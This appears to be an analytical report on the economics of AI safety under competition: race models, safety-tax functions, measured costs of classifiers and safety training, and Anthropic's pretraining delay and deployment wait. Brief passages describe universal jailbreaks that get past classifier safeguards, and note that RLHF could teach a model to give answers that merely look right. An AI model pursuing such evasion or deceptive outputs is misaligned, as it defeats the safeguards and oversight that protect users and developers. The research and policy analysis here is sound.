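Companies can often choose which kind of cost to take on. If a lab needs more chips for safety research, it can take them from capability research and finish later, take them from customers and sell less, or buy more. Gan gives a formula for the first option. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab at full speed gets through this period in 18 months, with 50% of its computing power spent on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Gan chose these numbers for a scenario, partly from another group's worked example, and they are not estimates for any real company.

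Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months and that a lab needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast. If x is the percentage that goes to capability research and T is the length of the period in months, then

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At x = 50 the right-hand side is 2^1.5, which gives T = 18. At x = 25 it is about 3.59, which gives T = 22.1. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

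| Share of computing power on capability research | Length of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 months | none |
| 45% | 18.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 40% | 19.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 30% | 21.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 10.2 months |

Halving the research share adds about four months to the original 18, rather than doubling the time to 36. Most of the difference is due to diminishing returns. With half the chips, research runs at about 71% of its old speed, which alone would stretch 18 months to 25.5. The rest is due to growth in computing power, because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

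Moving ten percentage points of a lab's chips from capability research to safety, which lowers capability research's share from 50% to 40%, causes a delay of about 1.3 months. It also triples the chips for safety research, which in this scenario makes safety knowledge grow about 37% faster. The growth rate does not triple because half of the learning needs no chips of its own and the other half has diminishing returns. If research speed rose in direct proportion to computing power, the delay would be about 1.7 months, so the estimate is not very sensitive to that assumption. However, the formula counts only chips, and a lab that is short of good researchers might lose more time by moving people than by moving computers.

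The effect on the lab's prospects depends on how much difference a month of head start makes. In Gan's baseline, each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab that is 1.3 months behind two level rivals has a 31% chance of the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. If each month doubled the odds instead, its chance would fall to about 17%. The figure of 1.08 is the value at which the model's labs choose to put half of their computing power into research, and Gan did not measure it.

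The lab could instead take the same ten percentage points from the computing power it sells to customers. It would still finish in 18 months, but it would have 22% less computing power to sell. Or it could buy a tenth more chips and use them all for safety, which would cost only money. In the scenario, that is less than one month's growth in computing power. A lab can turn a delay cost into a fixed cost this way only if suppliers still have chips to sell.

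### Work that money cannot hurry

Extra chips and staff help only with work that people can divide. A safety programme might need 200 researcher-months of testing, which any number of people can share, and three six-month experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. Twenty people would finish the testing in ten months and two hundred would finish it in one, but the programme would take eighteen months either way because the experiments have to follow one another. Spending more would speed up the testing, which is parallel work, but not the chain of experiments, which is serial work.

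Searching a model for harmful answers is mostly parallel, since a thousand testers can try a thousand kinds of request at once. Working out what it would mean for a system to have a goal, and then how to check which goal it has, is probably much more serial, because people have to understand the first question before they can ask the second one well. If much of alignment is like this, an advance that brings powerful AI two months closer can do more harm than good even if it gives safety researchers a great deal of useful material, because it helps with parallel work but leaves two months less for serial work.

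But some serial work can't begin early. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, suggests that some kinds of safety work may only start in earnest once a technology is capable enough, and that other things take time to think through or learn to use. Nobody can test a finished model for dangerous behaviour before it exists. Tests on an earlier version help, but the later one may have new abilities. Extra months early on are therefore useful for theory, but extra time to study the dangerous system itself has to come when that system is nearly ready.

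Tests on a finished model delay its release only if everything else is ready before they finish. If a company needs eight weeks to prepare servers and documentation, a six-week test run at the same time causes no delay, and a ten-week test delays release by two weeks. More testers can shorten some tests, but not a trial of how a system behaves over three months of use.

AI could weaken the distinction if AI systems do safety research. They may finish in days a chain of reasoning that would take people months, so a company could speed up serial work by buying more chips. Gan's model allows for this by letting the productivity of safety research change with capability, though the calibration keeps it constant. Faster reasoning would shorten theoretical work most and help less with experiments that have to run for a set time. People would also still need time to decide whether to trust the results,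 particularly if the systems doing the research are the ones whose alignment is in doubt.

### How the tax changes as systems improve

Cotton-Barratt treats the safety tax as a function rather than a single figure. The function gives the safety investment a technology needs at each level of capability. He measures both safety and capability by what people put in, such as dollars or researcher-months. A safety tax of 10% means that total investment in safety so far is a tenth of total investment in capability.

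Some solutions can be reused with little further investment. Builders who have learned to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them, even in much larger buildings. Computer security requires continuing investment because each new kind of system gives attackers new openings. Most problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every message slightly longer. Developing the codes was largely a fixed cost, and the longer messages are a running cost.

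Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine measures because researchers have nothing important left to discover. In between, people have to fund both routine measures and the research into which measures work. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether the world can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and how high the tax stays afterwards. Coordination would be fairly easy if the tax never went above 0.1%, but it would have to be very serious if safety ever needed a thousand times as much investment as capability.

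A sudden peak in the safety tax can turn a cost in money into a delay. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on capability and $1 billion on safety, and its next model will take another $1 billion of capability work but needs a safety tax of 50%. Its total safety spending then has to reach $5.5 billion, so it must spend another $4.5 billion. If the company can spend $1 billion a month, it has to work only on safety for four and a half months. It could have spread that work over the previous two years if it had seen the peak coming and the work had been possible on weaker models.

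Cotton-Barratt thinks the cost of AI safety will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. That would be near the end of the race, when time is shortest. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the capability range and only about three months to get through the second. If the peak fell in the second half, the lab would have to do the hardest safety work in those three months or stop and wait.

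The tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, like the contour lines on a map. Someone who knows how large a tax the world will accept can read the resulting risk off the curves. When engineers understand a problem well, the curves lie close together, and a little more spending greatly reduces the risk. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Two companies could then spend the same amount, with one believing it had almost removed the danger and the other believing it had hardly begun, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong.

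His curves include money and effort but not calendar time. He notes that the model leaves out serial work and that its totals mix the cost of research with the cost of applying it. Two technologies could have the same curve even if one needed a large team for a month and the other a small team for five years. A company in a race could manage a month's delay but probably not five years.

### What a racing company can afford

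A rich company with a two-month lead can pay for an expensive laboratory, strong security and hundreds of safety researchers without losing its lead. But if it holds its model back for a three-month trial, it will fall behind, even if the trial costs almost nothing. The share of its budget that a company spends on safety is therefore a poor guide to whether competition is making it careless, because a company that spends generously may still skip a test that would take too long.

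A company can avoid some of this delay by writing its tests while the model is still in training, practising them on earlier models and keeping outside reviewers on standby. These steps save weeks in exchange for a fixed cost, and the company can take them without its rivals' cooperation. Smaller competitors may not be able to afford them, so a rule requiring all of them would favour the largest companies.

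Preparation can't remove the delays from serial research or long trials of finished systems. A common rule makes these delays easier to bear than the other burdens of safety, because it slows every company equally. Step 3 of the argument is therefore most plausible where adequate safety takes time that preparation can't save. A company's lead should be compared with the months of delay that remain after preparation.

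## What safety measures cost AI companies today

AI companies have measured the running costs of safety much better than its fixed costs or the delays it causes. The most precise figures are for filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, because companies can count the extra computation and the refused requests.

### Filters and rerouted requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model they protect. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about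 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai.

If a company spends 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on computation, an overhead of 23.7% costs it another 14 cents, more than a third of the 40 cents it had left. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and the refusals made the first system less practical, and describe a cheaper one.

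The first stage of the new two-stage system is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the second stage combines the probe's output with that of a separate AI model. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead only to a closer look. An earlier version used a small AI model instead of the probe. That small model cost about a third as much to run as the second-stage model and passed on about a tenth of the traffic, so together they cost roughly 43% as much as running the second-stage model on everything.

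The final system uses less than a fortieth of the computation of a single filter that reads every exchange, and that filter uses about 50% more than the 2025 design. If the 2025 design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, the final system adds a little under 1%, or about half a cent in the pricing example. This estimate is rough because the filters guarded different models, and any filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more computation to run. In a trial, the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

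The cheaper system, which uses the probe, was also harder to jailbreak. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The version without the probe had also done well in the official tests, but expert attackers working outside those tests later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

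In about a year, Anthropic's researchers cut the running cost of this measure by a factor of more than 20, without needing an agreement with any rival. This is a good example of reducing the cost of safety instead of accepting it. But the filters only stop people from misusing a model in a few fields. They don't address the harder part of alignment, which is preventing harm from a model that has harmful aims of its own.

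A company can also send risky requests to a weaker model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers questions on some risky topics, and its main example is cybersecurity. The safeguards that redirect these questions trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and it accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests as a result.

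The 5% includes requests that the safeguards were right to catch, and users still get an answer when a request is caught, so customers lose less than the figure suggests. It still suggests that running costs can rise as models improve, because a more capable model is dangerous on more topics. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide at the start of July with new usage limits and another new classifier that could produce false positives.

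### Safety training and reasoning scores

Safety training can also make a model less capable. Early studies looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study. They found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which blends the versions of a model from before and after RLHF.

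Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Teaching a model to do this can undo some of its earlier safety training, so the developer may have to repeat that training. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured the effect of this retraining on two reasoning models, DeepSeek 32B and LIMO. Training on a set of examples called DirectRefusal made both models less harmful but lowered their accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.16 and 14.64 points. Training on another set, SafeChain, lowered accuracy less but also restored less safety.

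Few companies could accept a loss of 15 points, but much of it may come from safety examples that don't match the model's own writing. Developers usually take these examples from another model or from people. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote them to resemble what the model in training would have written. Compared with ordinary safety training, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with the DirectRefusal examples and by 21.2% with the R1-ACT examples, and the models stayed about as safe. Models also lost more ability when the examples were less like their own writing. These gains are relative to models that had already lost accuracy through safety training, so they don't show that the loss fell to zero.

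*SAVeR²* (November 2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as J₀ − J₁, where J₀ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J₁ is its score afterwards, or as zero if the score did not fall. Like the narrow sense of "alignment tax", this definition counts only lost ability. The paper proposes a training method meant to keep the tax at zero. The method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and then rewards answers that meet checkable standards.

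DeepSeek 32B and LIMO are far smaller than the models that leading companies sell, and their safety training was a separate last step. A company can mix safety training into the rest of its training and has more chances to repair the damage. The 15-point loss is probably closer to what a crude method causes than to what Anthropic or OpenAI sees in its own models.

### Staff and computing power

The leading AI companies don't publish what share of their staff or computing power currently goes to safety. The closest available figure comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had recently moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for the indefinite future, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Outsiders can't calculate the share without knowing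 the size of the technical staff, since 100 people would be 10% of a staff of 1,000 but 2% of a staff of 5,000.

These people came from the teams that build and run Anthropic's models, so part of this fixed cost will be a delay unless the company quickly replaces them.

Individual projects give some idea of smaller fixed costs. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newest filters, which is roughly one person's working year. The paper on those filters has 29 authors, all from Anthropic, but doesn't record how much of their time the work took. Such costs are trivial for a company that raised about $81 billion in its stock market debut.

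### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic mainly wanted the six weeks to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It will extend the delay if it has not made satisfactory progress by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

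Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

However, Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks. It kept doing research on a smaller scale, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects this research to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the loss from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. In the group's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group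 thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei is describing a delay in starting one model's training, and Lifland a delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Both could be right, in which case Anthropic would have gained six weeks to secure and align a model before building it, and lost only a few days' progress. That would be well worth it for the company, but it would hardly slow AI development.

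Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining was real. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the discussion site LessWrong, asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining one generation of models. If so, it would have used its computing power for later stages of training anyway, and the delay would have cost it almost nothing. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

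A delay that reaches customers costs more. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). According to Rojas, it was waiting for better classifiers against misuse, and it also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. Rojas does not say how long either step lasted. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he does not quantify these losses in that passage.

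Data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, suggest how quickly such losses could grow. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models there now have a half-life of about six weeks, and that most of the AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. A company that released nothing new for six weeks might therefore lose about half the use of its latest model. This estimate is pessimistic, because some customers leave an old model for a newer one from the same company, and Vercel's customers are software developers, who can switch more easily than most.

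Investors did not seem worried. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month delay.

### The 14-day wait

During the 14 days, Anthropic will not use the new model for research that aims to make later models more capable. The promise still allows it to sell the model and use it for safety research, and its researchers can carry on with older models. The wait therefore slows the company's research somewhat but need not reduce its sales.

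How much a 14-day wait slows a company depends partly on how often it releases models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The gaps were 57 and 60 days, so 14 days is about a quarter of the time between Opus releases. Across all its models, Anthropic averaged one release every 26 days between July and late September, and 14 days is more than half of that. The Opus gap is probably the better guide, because the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier.

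Amodei proposes that legislation start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. At the pace of Opus releases, a 60-day wait would end just after the next model appeared, so a company would nearly always do its research with the previous generation. With a 90-day wait, it would be one or two generations behind.

Suppose a new model lets researchers work k times as fast as the old one did. In a wait of w days, they do only as much as the new model would have let them do in w/k days. The wait then costs

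w × (1 − 1/k) days.

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back 2.3 days. If it doubles the speed, the wait sets research back 7 days. The delay would reach the full 14 days only if research with the old model were worthless by comparison.

Such losses add up over several generations, because each late model makes the next one later. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model from Lifland's group and estimated that a 14-day wait would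 delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Since both analyses depend on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days far too short. To be generous to Anthropic, he assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before the company can no longer stop its AI, and that it makes no progress during the waits. Even then, the company gains only 6 × 14 = 84 days. If each new model merely doubled the speed of research, the gain would fall to 42 days by the formula above.

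Häggström acknowledges that Amodei wants the law to require longer waits, but objects that Amodei won't adopt them without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, unconditionally.

This is a convincing criticism of the 14-day wait as protection, because researchers are unlikely to solve a hard alignment problem in an extra 84 days. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and Reuters reported that Anthropic may lengthen it. Lifland, who also wants far more than 14 days, still counts it as useful practice. The clearest evidence of cost is the gap of at least 46 days per model between the wait Amodei recommends for every company and the one Anthropic has adopted alone. Reuters took this gap as a sign of pressure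 from investors and competitors.

Tests before release also take time, but companies do not publish a standard length for them. In November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a legal minimum, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. During that period, a company could use a new model internally only for safety testing, which is stricter than Anthropic's wait. The minimum might need to rise because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many AI agents work together or when a task goes on for a long time. A company could keep training the model in the meantime and submit early versions for testing, so the delay would be shorter than the minimum.

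### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work may improve a product enough to more than pay for itself. RLHF is the usual example. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what the user wants. RLHF trains it to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to most customers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was both safer and more useful after RLHF. Some alignment researchers therefore want to find other methods with a "negative alignment tax", which companies would adopt out of self-interest.

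Spending on security may also pay for itself, since anyone who steals a model's weights takes much of the owner's lead. Whether other safety measures hurt a company's business depends on what it would have done without them. The safeguards on Fable 5 make it a slightly worse product than the same model without them. But without safeguards, Anthropic might not have sold Fable 5 to the public at all. It had restricted the earlier Claude Mythos Preview because of that model's hacking ability.

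Safety methods that also improve a product can still put a company at a disadvantage. RLHF makes a model both safer and more helpful, but most of its commercial value comes from the helpfulness. A company that trained only for helpfulness would avoid the refusals that annoy customers. Similarly, an AI agent works better if it thinks through the consequences of an action first, but it takes slightly longer if it also has to consider whether the action is ethical. Even a method that improves a product is a burden in a race if spending the same money elsewhere would have improved the product more.

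A more serious problem is that RLHF trains a model to avoid only the faults that human raters can see. If a model does work that people can't check, the same training could teach it to give answers that merely look right. Methods that make today's models useful may therefore fail on much stronger ones, and companies would have no commercial reason to develop a replacement until the failure became visible.

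The argument for coordination depends on how much harder it is to build a safe, very powerful AI system than a dangerous one. That difference could be very large even if every safety method in use today improved the products that use it. A safety method that makes AI more profitable also attracts more investment, which can speed up the race.

### Known sizes and missing figures

| Measure | Kind of cost | Size |
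|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Running | 23.7% more computation; refusal rate up 0.38 points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Running | Roughly 1% more computation; 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Sending some Fable 5 requests to an older model | Running | Fewer than 5% of sessions |
| Safety training with DirectRefusal examples | Running, through weaker answers | About 15 points of reasoning accuracy on two small models |
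| Testing the newest filters | Fixed | More than 1,700 hours |
| Moving Anthropic staff to safety | Fixed, partly delay | Dozens of people, then more than 100; share of staff unknown |
| Postponing pretraining | Delay | At least six weeks for one model; two or three days for dangerous capabilities in Lifland's model |
| 14-day wait | Delay | About two to four weeks in total in Lifland's model |
| 60- to 90-day wait, proposed for law | Delay | About two to five months in total in Lifland's model |

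Most of these figures come from one company, which has been more open about its safety costs than its rivals but also has an interest in how the figures look. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use for safety research, or how much revenue they have lost by pausing model releases.

Nobody has aligned systems that surpass people at nearly everything, so there are only estimates of what it would take, and these are in years. Amodei wrote in his September essay, as quoted by Gould and Bostock, that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI systems help with the safety research. A single extra year is almost three times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

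## How large the cost must be for the argument to hold

AI companies have so far accepted safety delays of weeks, while estimates of the time needed to align very powerful systems run to years. The argument for coordination holds when adequate safety requires a larger sacrifice than a company would find worthwhile on its own. Two calculations help locate that point. The first gives the time a leader can spend on safety and still finish first, and the second gives the chance of winning that a company should be willing to give up for a safer system.

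### How many months a leader can spend

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, complete safety always reduces capability by one unit, and a leader can sustain a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. The published model doesn't include time, but it is easy to add. Suppose complete safety takes k months, and a safety level of s takes k·s months.

A follower Δ months behind can win only if it spends over Δ fewer months on safety than the leader does. Its safety level is then just below s − Δ/k, which is also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as the leader chooses no more than

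s = Δ/(k·e).

With a 3-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, a leader can afford complete safety if it takes 6 months. If complete safety takes 12 months, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.5. In general, the leader can't reach complete safety alone when

k > Δ/e.

The leader can spend Δ/e months on safety, however much safety that time provides. In the example this is six months, twice the lead. The leader can spend that long and still finish first because the follower also fears disaster. If complete safety takes six months, the follower could win only by spending less than three months on safety, which would leave a more than 50% chance of disaster. That is no better for the follower than letting a safe rival win, so it spends about three months on safety.

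The formula uses the follower's enmity. Even a leader that cares only about avoiding disaster can't spend much longer than its lead on safety work if its rival is desperate to win. If the rival doesn't believe in the danger, it will skip safety work altogether, and the leader can spend only Δ months on it.

When the leader has several rivals, a more distant one may limit its time on safety more than the closest one does. Suppose one rival is two months behind with an enmity of 0.2, and another is five months behind with an enmity of 1. The leader could spend ten months on safety without provoking the closer rival, but only five without provoking the more distant one.

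The formula also assumes that each step towards complete safety takes equally long. If it doesn't, the leader can sustain a safety level of s as long as the work between (1 − e)s and s takes no longer than its lead. When the last precautions are the slowest, partial safety is easier to sustain but complete safety is harder. Suppose the time rises with the square of the safety level, so that in a 12-month programme the first half of the safety level takes three months and the second half takes nine. A leader with a 3-month lead and an enmity of 0.5 can then reach a safety level of 0.58, compared with 0.5 if every step took equally long. But it can reach complete safety only if the whole programme takes four months or less, compared with six months if every step took equally long.

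### When a delay is worth a smaller chance of winning

A company rarely knows whether a delay will make it lose the race. At most, it knows that the delay will lower its chance of winning.

Suppose a company has a probability p of winning, and its system would cause a disaster with probability r. If the rival wins, the probability of disaster is q. With the same payoffs as before, a rival's victory is worth

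B = (1 − q)(1 − e)

to the company, and the company expects p(1 − r) + (1 − p)B in total. A delay lowers its chance of winning from p to p′ and its own risk from r to r′. Comparing the two totals shows that the delay pays if

p′(1 − r′ − B) > p(1 − r − B).

In one example, two evenly matched companies each have a 30% risk of disaster, and a delay would cut one company's risk to 10%. With an enmity of 0.5, B is 0.35, and the delay is worthwhile if the company keeps at least a 32% chance of winning. With an enmity of 1, it has to keep at least a 39% chance. With an enmity of 0, any delay is worthwhile, because the company doesn't mind who wins.

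Converting these limits into months requires knowing how much each month of head start raises a lab's odds of winning. In Gan's model of racing labs, each month multiplies the odds by about 1.08. The table compares this with a race in which each month doubles them.

| Enmity | Lowest acceptable chance of winning | Longest worthwhile delay if a month multiplies the odds by 1.08 | Longest worthwhile delay if a month doubles the odds |
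|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 5.9 months | 0.7 months |
| 0.5 | 32% | 9.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 0.2 | 21% | 17.5 months | 1.9 months |

Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.2 triples the delay that a company should accept. Making each month more decisive cuts that delay by a factor of nine. Estimates of either number are little more than guesses, and the second gets much less attention than it deserves.

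The same test applies to a delay like Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining. Suppose the delay puts a company a full six weeks further behind, and the company's enmity is 0.5. In the slower race, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the company's risk from 30% to 28%. In the race where each month doubles the odds, it would have to cut the risk to about 2%.

How risky a company thinks its rival is also matters. A company with an enmity of 0.5 has to keep a 36% chance of winning if it thinks its rival's risk is 60%, compared with 32% if it thinks the risk is 30%. At 60%, even a company with an enmity of 0 has to keep a 30% chance, because it wants to win to prevent its rival's disaster. So a company that believes it is unusually careful has a reason to hurry. Companies can't all be right about this, but if they all believe it about themselves, they all hurry.

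The best choice for the company may also differ from the best choice for everyone else. With an enmity of 0.5 and a rival risk of 30%, the company would refuse a delay that cut its chance of winning to 25%, even though the delay would lower the overall chance of disaster from 30% to 25%. If the rival's risk were 60%, the same delay would raise the overall chance from 45% to 47.5%. In that case, people who care only about safety should want a rule that slows both companies rather than a delay by the careful one alone.

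All these figures hold the rival's risk fixed. If the rival also used safety methods developed during the delay, and this cut its risk from 30% to 20%, the company could let its chance of winning fall to 25% instead of 32%. Publishing safety research can therefore make a delay easier to justify, even for a company that wants to win.

### When safety and performance barely conflict

Neither calculation matters much if a safe system takes hardly any longer to build than a dangerous one. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied how the size of this trade-off affects a race, using the model mentioned earlier in which developers divide computing power between safety and performance.

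In the model, θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0, better performance has no effect on safety. If θ is 1, a developer that doubles its system's performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, unless it also spends more on safety. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the safety tax may be small or absent where only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars.

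Suppose that performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and a developer quadruples the computing power for each. Performance doubles, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(1 − θ). Those odds rise by about 41% if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by half if θ is 2. So when the trade-off is steep (θ above 1), a developer can use four times as much computing power for safety and still build a more dangerous system.

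When the trade-off is slight, evenly matched developers stay safe. The greater danger is then a large gap between developers, because the weaker one cuts corners to keep up. When the trade-off is steep, evenly matched developers cut corners to get ahead of each other. A government subsidising computing power should then usually help the stronger developer, which can spend part of its larger lead on safety. If the trade-off is very steep, a modest subsidy to any developer does harm.

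A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, since the others can no longer compete. But this assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A company that also earned money from a more capable system would have a reason to keep pushing performance after its rivals gave up.

The model is too complicated for algebraic proofs, so Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of parameter values. They also don't know the value of θ for real AI systems. As an example of a slight trade-off, they cite research on language models in which helpful and harmless versions improved similarly with size. That is encouraging for chatbots, but an agent with harmful aims of its own might become much harder to make safe as it grew more capable.

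In terms of the limit Δ/e, a slight trade-off means a small k, and a lead of a few days may be enough. The size of actual leads matters only when safety takes a significant amount of time.

### How far ahead the leading companies are

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or nearly 1.2 points a month, so dividing a gap in points by 1.2 gives roughly the gap in months.

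*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record index score of 174 on 9 November 2026, beating the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate of progress, 5 points is a lead of about 4.3 months. But by 17 November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names them as the top two models on the index.

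A more direct measure of a lead is the time a rival takes to match a record. The table covers each record since November 2025 and combines Epoch's scores with the models' release dates.

| Record | Date | First model from another company to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
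| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 86 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About a week |

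The waits range from about a week to four months, with a median of a little over two months. This agrees with Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The two ways of measuring a lead can give very different results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, it was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best model on the index, or five months of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic passed it in 47 days. Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the general public. Public scores are therefore a poor guide to what companies have in their laboratories, and a company that thinks it has several months to spare may be wrong.

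Google is close behind or level, depending on the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the leaders, a gap of about two and a half months. Google took first place on a testing company's separate index on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored slightly higher three weeks later but ranked third.

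In Epoch's data from 1 September, OpenAI's best public model was less than a month behind Anthropic's, while those of Google, xAI and Meta were 4.6, 5.4 and 6.3 months behind. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to slow down together at that point, they would have had more than four months before any other company caught up, instead of a few weeks. An agreement between two companies can therefore let them delay longer without being overtaken, even if nobody else joins, though a Chinese company, Moonshot, was about as close as Google.

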